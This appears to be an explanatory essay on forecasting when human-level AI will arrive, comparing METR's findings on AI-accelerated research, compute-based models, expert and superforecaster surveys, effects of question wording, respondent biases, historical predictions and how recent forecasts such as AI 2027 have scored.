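The first method relies on simulations that were very unlikely under the model. When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the result may be due to chance, but the model may also be wrong in ways that affect the forecast. The group looked for a mistake and reached no firm conclusion. The date moved later when the group also required the simulations to match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May.

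METR's report was the biggest single influence on the forecast, but Anthropic redacted the parts a forecaster would need most. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists some of the redacted parts, including the breakdown of progress into compute, data and algorithms, the predictions for future models, and the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. The other methods give only limited support, because the automation levels and productivity estimates also come from Anthropic. If the true speed-up is at the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution is no larger than Ryan Greenblatt had already predicted for 2026, and that would be a weak reason to bring any date forward.

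Replies to the forecast differ in how much of it they accept. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks people should have shortened their forecasts months earlier because of the companies' own statements. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says METR's report "is missing too much". Cotra is much more alarmed, but wants "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". According to Mother Jones, even most people in AI safety think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

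A date of 2027 is a serious possibility, but the public evidence doesn't justify calling it likely.

### Models that give decades

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that AI was about twenty years away from fully automating remote work. He doubts that AI can rapidly speed up its own progress by improving its software alone, because research also needs compute. He also expects some abilities that people find easy, such as staying coherent over long projects, to take far more compute than the reasoning that AI has already mastered.

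A simple calculation shows how these assumptions lead to estimates of decades. It assumes that effective compute grows 15-fold a year for three years, then at a quarter of that rate on a logarithmic scale, as the rule of Whitfill and colleagues would suggest if compute grew only 1.5-fold a year. The amounts of effective compute still needed are invented. The last column assumes that AI permanently makes progress 1.8 times as fast, about what METR's central estimates imply for Anthropic.

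| Increase in effective compute still needed | Wait with no slowdown | Wait with a slowdown | Wait with a slowdown and AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000-fold | 4 years | 6 years | 2 years |
| A billion-fold | 8 years | 22 years | 8 years |

Human-level AI is about twenty years away only if today's AI is still far from that level, growth in compute slows, and AI does little to speed up its own development. If any one of these conditions fails, the wait falls to eight years or less. But METR measured AI's effect on development while compute was still growing quickly, and that effect may weaken once chips are scarce.

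Forecasters with short and long timelines therefore disagree mainly about how far AI is from human level, how fast compute will grow after about 2028, and how strong the feedback loop is. Companies' quarterly spending figures provide evidence on compute, and Anthropic could publish much of the evidence METR saw on the feedback loop. The remaining distance is harder to measure because nobody knows how much compute it will take to produce the abilities that today's tests leave out.

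## What forecasters say and how earlier forecasts turned out

Most published dates for human-level AI are people's judgements rather than results from a model of compute or time horizons. AI Impacts has asked researchers for a date in four surveys since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, and puts the same questions to superforecasters, who have predicted political events unusually well in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers.

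Smaller polls and individual forecasts show a wider range. In a poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech. The blogger Scott Alexander gives his dates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, and NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* gives those of Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, the median date for a first general AI has mostly been in the early 2030s since 2023.

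| Forecast made | Who | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields | possibly as early as 2026 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 researchers, AI Impacts | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| December 2024 | Same survey | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2098 |
| March 2025 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI | 2030 to 2035 |
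| 2025 | Ege Erdil, Mechanize | Full automation of remote work | about 2045 |
| October 2025 | Andrej Karpathy | AGI | about 2035 |
| April–May 2026 | Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI in all non-physical work, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| April–May 2026 | Superforecasters, same panel | Same | 2047 |
| October 2026 | 103 researchers, Cybernews | AI that matches a well-trained person across many intellectual tasks | 2029 to 2031 |
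| Undated | Scott Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Late 2026 | Alex Turner | Superintelligence | late 2027 to mid-2028 |

The dates for the surveys, for Alexander, and for Kokotajlo and Lifland are medians. Amodei named a year he thought possible, which is a much weaker claim than a median estimate. The Cybernews range is the period that contains the median answer.

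Different definitions explain only some of the spread. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a later date than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, even though the institute asked only about non-physical work and AI Impacts' definition includes plumbing and surgery. One reason is that the institute's question requires a product on the market and a panel majority that agrees it is AGI, while AI Impacts asks only whether machines could do the work. Another is that the two groups hold different views.

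Both surveys predate METR's report on faster research at Anthropic. AI Impacts collected its answers just three months after the first reasoning models appeared. Two weeks after METR's study, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. But a news report of striking individual views can't show how much the typical researcher's forecast has changed.

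### How the wording moves the date

AI Impacts' 2023 survey shows how unstable such dates are, because it asked the same population about much the same thing in several ways. Grace and colleagues got these answers:

| What the survey asked | Wait for human level, from 2023 |
|---|---|
| In how many years will the chance for every task be 10%, 50% and 90%? | 17 years |
| What is the chance for every task within 10, 20 and 50 years? | 34 years |
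| Every task, both formats combined | 24 years |
| How far has your own field come since you joined it? (extrapolated) | 19 years |
| When could machines do every occupation? | 93 years |

The first two rows differ only in whether the researchers supplied the years or the probabilities, yet one wait is twice as long as the other. Respondents may have taken the offered periods of 10, 20 and 50 years as a hint about which answers were sensible. The headline date of 2047 blends the two results, 2040 and 2057.

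Besides the order of the questions, a difference in wording could help explain the gap of about seventy years between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume no major disruption to science. This might account for a few years of the gap, but it could account for all seventy only if respondents expected something close to a collapse of research.

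An easier definition of human-level AI can change the forecast date surprisingly little. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a late 2019 survey whose definition required machines to beat the median paid worker at only 90% of economically relevant tasks. The researchers surveyed gave even odds of this happening by 2060. AI Impacts' 2016 survey, whose definition required every task, found even odds by 2061.

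So a large change in the definition moved the median by one year, while a change in the format of the question moved it by 17 years. People answering such questions seem to have a rough sense of how far off advanced AI is, and they give earlier or later dates depending on how they are asked. They probably don't work out what the definition requires and then estimate how long it will take.

### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

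AI Impacts writes to everyone it can reach who recently published at leading AI conferences or journals. Portfolio reports that for the latest round, AI Impacts contacted 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The response rate has fallen from 21% in 2016, as reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. The latest results would be unrepresentative if the roughly 90% who didn't answer hold different views from those who did.

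Katja Grace, who runs the surveys, gives some reasons to think the respondents are representative in AI Impacts' FAQ on its methods. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the organisers paid people about $50 to take part. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so AI safety enthusiasts can't have dominated the sample. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply than others and expected human-level AI sooner, so correcting for that would make the median forecast earlier. Grace still describes the forecasts as rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable.

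These checks can't correct for people who were never invited. Portfolio notes that the leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on, so their researchers are probably under-represented. Including them would add information, because they know more than anyone about unreleased models, but it would also add a conflict of interest, because they own shares in companies whose value depends on rapid progress.

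Anyone who makes a career in AI probably thinks the field has good prospects, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this optimism among the known biases of expert surveys. The bias seems to be stronger among people who work on general intelligence specifically. Of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 poll, 72 came from a conference on AGI and only 29 were among the most cited authors in AI, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). The poll's median was 2040, and *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) says that the AGI groups gave the earliest dates.

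Leaders of AI companies need investors, and predicting human-level AI within a few years helps them raise money. Sceptics can have financial interests too. Yann LeCun, for example, has founded a company to build an alternative to language models. Knowing a forecaster's interests is not enough to tell whether the forecast is wrong, but it is a reason to check their track record.

Forecasts of AGI can't be scored until people agree on what counts as AGI, so the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel when most of its members will agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the panel will argue about it for a decade should answer 2045. Such questions are easy to misreport. According to a discussion beneath *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its account of an earlier question of this kind. A critic, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's*,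 complained that panelists had to choose among slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and could not reject all three.

### Is it always twenty years away?

There is an old joke that human-level AI is twenty years away and always will be. It goes back to 1965, when Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His condition is nearly the same as AI Impacts' "every occupation", for which the latest median forecast is 2098.

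The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online catalogue, lists Simon's forecast alongside others:

| Made | Forecaster | Prediction | Years allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | Computer as world chess champion | 10 |
| 1965 | Herbert Simon | Machines able to do any human work | 20 |
| 1965 | I. J. Good | Ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | 35 |
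| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | Problem of AI substantially solved | a generation |
| 1970 | Marvin Minsky | General intelligence of an average person | 3 to 8 |
| 1988 | Hans Moravec | Humanlike abilities | about 22 |

Minsky later said that the 1970 quotation misrepresented him. The catalogue also covers only predictions that have failed or are still open, so it can't show what researchers in general believed. But *Forecasting Transformative AI* reports that most of the people Donald Michie polled at a London lecture series in 1972 expected something like human-level AI to take at least 50 years. They were right that it would not exist by 2022, at least by any definition in use now.

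Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39, until Deep Blue won in 1997. If Simon's twenty-year forecast for machines doing all human work were off by the same factor, it would come true in 2043. This isn't a sound way to forecast AI, but the chess example shows that a missed deadline doesn't refute the underlying prediction.

The best-known test of the joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away is a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to*. They used a collection of 257 statements about AI's future made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Over a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. If the dates had been spread evenly over the fifty years after each prediction, only a fifth would have fallen in that range. The predictions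 did cluster around twenty years, though most forecasters gave a date outside the range.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but AI Impacts later found that this comparison rested on a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had read a column as recording whether each person was an expert, when it recorded how the person had arrived at the prediction, so the "expert" group could include non-experts who relied on expert opinion and leave out experts who used a model. When AI Impacts sorted people by occupation, the groups differed, and AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers did. The mistake didn't affect the cluster at 15 to 25 years. The mistaken result is still in circulation. BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* paraphrases the philosopher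 Émile Torres citing 2012 research, apparently this paper, to argue that expert polls on AI have a poor record.

Repeated surveys are a better test of the joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away than a collection of quotations, which mixes different people and definitions. If the joke were true, the median date predicted in the surveys would move a year later every year.

| Survey | Even odds by | Years away |
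|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 2040 | 27 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts' four surveys, which used the same definition, contradict the joke. The median date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, so the wait shrank by about as many years as had passed. The date then moved 19 years earlier in less than three years. "About twenty years" describes what researchers said in 2023 and 2024, but by the end of 2026 the latest median date is about 15 years away.

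The direction of these changes might be informative. Forecasters who expect next year's news to make their date earlier should make it earlier now, so good forecasters should revise in either direction about equally often. AI Impacts' median moved earlier three times in a row. Three moves in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time by chance, and each survey asked partly different people, so this is weak evidence that researchers react too slowly. The size of the last two moves is more telling. Together they shifted the median by 17 years in under three years, mostly between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. The median is not a precise estimate if it can move that far that quickly among researchers who know the field well.

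### How recent forecasts scored

Many shorter-term forecasts have reached their deadlines, though it is too early to check any for 2042. The results below come from several groups of forecasters, and some of the deadlines haven't passed.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | July 2025 |
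| FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks, same date | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking tasks, same date | 62% | 82% |
| 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| A famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 | announced September 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
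| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |

The Olympiad forecasts come from a 2022 tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, which the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) has scored. The superforecasters gave the outcome a 2.3% chance, and events that unlikely do sometimes happen. But the experts gave it 3.7 times that probability, so in this case knowledge of AI helped more than skill at forecasting. The record on FrontierMath and the next two rows comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Its median forecaster did well overall, was almost exactly right about FrontierMath and badly underestimated only Cybench.

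In October 2026, Todd reviewed his own and other people's forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated the pace of AI progress. In August 2025, as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. His forecasts for both tests were above the panel's average. By his account, the superforecasters and the public did worst, the AI experts did somewhat better, and only the company leaders were too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected in six months took six to eighteen months.

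He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he assumed a rate halfway between the old and the new, but the faster rate continued. He also misjudged progress on benchmarks where scores were still low. Going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark roughly doubles the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, as does going from 10% to 20%, but people who look only at the two-point gain tend to expect another two points.

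Todd is evaluating his own work, and he chose which forecasts to discuss, but many of the figures come from a panel that recorded its answers in advance. His findings probably differ from Epoch AI's because of who took part and when, since both give the same FrontierMath score for the end of 2025.

Forecasters missed the progress in mathematics by the widest margin. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that AI Impacts' 2023 respondents expected AI to need 27 years, or until 2050, to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems. A year later the median was about 2054, even though the same respondents, as a group, had moved their forecast for AI that can do every task up to 2042. They apparently expected machines to do all human work 12 years before solving such a problem. Within two years OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes solution,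 which still needs full checking, and the confirmed proof of the Riemann hypothesis had followed. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

AI's ability to forecast is another example. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver said AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. In 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* supported Cowen's prediction. It found no statistically significant differences between the best AI systems and the superforecasters, but that could also mean the benchmark needs more questions. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services,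 disputes the institute's reading of an earlier survey on the same subject.

### The score of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by what is now the AI Futures Project, was very specific and widely mocked. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* quotes Gary Marcus calling it science fiction. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and moved his own forecast to around 2030. He has since moved it earlier.

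According to Todd's summary, the project estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in its own scenario. The scenario was too cautious about company earnings. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

At 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, the superintelligence it predicts for late 2027 would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029, close to what Kokotajlo forecast in the middle of 2026. But the grade covers only the scenario's first 18 months, in which AI improves quickly under human direction. A good score for that period is little evidence for the scenario's more remarkable prediction, that AI then takes over the research and progress becomes many times faster. The scenario also did badly by another measure even in those 18 months. The hundredfold gap that Naam found between its task lengths and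 real ones equals nearly seven doublings, which would take over two years at one doubling every four months.

### Tests and their effects

The scenario's predictions were least accurate about real work, and other forecasts follow a similar pattern. Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate the speed of progress on benchmarks and mathematics. Their errors about AI's effects in the world have been smaller and more mixed. Revenue and use at work slightly exceeded most people's expectations, though Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Nearly everyone correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

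Forecasters have often expected AI's effects to come sooner than they did. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Researchers have not always predicted AI's abilities too late, either. AI Impacts surveyed researchers about the same 18 tasks in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and for 15 of them researchers gave later dates in the later surveys. The estimates for truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants also moved later.

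Forecasts of what AI can do and of what employers do with it therefore need separate dates. Scott Alexander puts even odds on AI being capable of 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and even odds on AI then taking less than ten years to actually do half of them. Adding the two medians is only a rough guide, but it puts the effect on work in the mid-2040s, about twenty years from now, compared with eight years for the capability. Someone told only "twenty years" could be wrong by a decade about either date.

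### What a short record says about a long forecast

If forecasters underestimated the pace of progress on FrontierMath, their date for AGI may also be too late. Todd expected a score of 97% about five years after his forecast, but AI came close in 13 months, more than four times as fast. If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts were wrong by the same factor, a mechanical correction would shorten their 24-year forecast for AGI to five or six years.

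That correction is almost certainly too large. Companies train models on the kind of checkable problem that FrontierMath contains. The institute defines AGI as able to do nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, so its arrival date depends on the abilities that improve slowest, and nobody has a long record of forecasting those. A panel that greatly underestimates progress in mathematics could still expect AI to match a good hospital manager's judgement sooner than it will.

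The record also contains less evidence than its length suggests. When all the outcomes are correlated to the same degree, ρ, the number of independent results that n questions are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 1.9. The recent benchmark questions are probably strongly correlated, since reasoning models raised nearly all the scores at once. A forecaster who missed that one development would have got most of the questions wrong, and one who foresaw it would have appeared highly skilled.

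*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites research showing that the same superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions, but those questions were mostly about the coming months. Nobody has been able to show skill at forecasting twenty years ahead, because only three non-overlapping twenty-year periods have passed since Simon's forecast.

Some of the panel's long-range forecasts can be checked against its short-range ones, though. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The experts' median answer was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028. The experts also expected AI to handle 3.4-hour tasks at that success rate at the end of 2026. To reach eight hours by the middle of 2030, the task length would then have to double roughly every three years. The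 superforecasters' implied doubling time is about 15 months. METR's long-run estimate of the doubling time is seven months, and the recent figure is about four months.

Medians from separate questions needn't fit together exactly, but a gap this wide means the typical expert expected a drastic slowdown to begin almost at once. It had not begun by May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes (about four hours in a later version of its chart), up from the starting point of 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. If the experts' 2050 date for AGI rests on the same expectation, that date is too late unless the slowdown comes soon.
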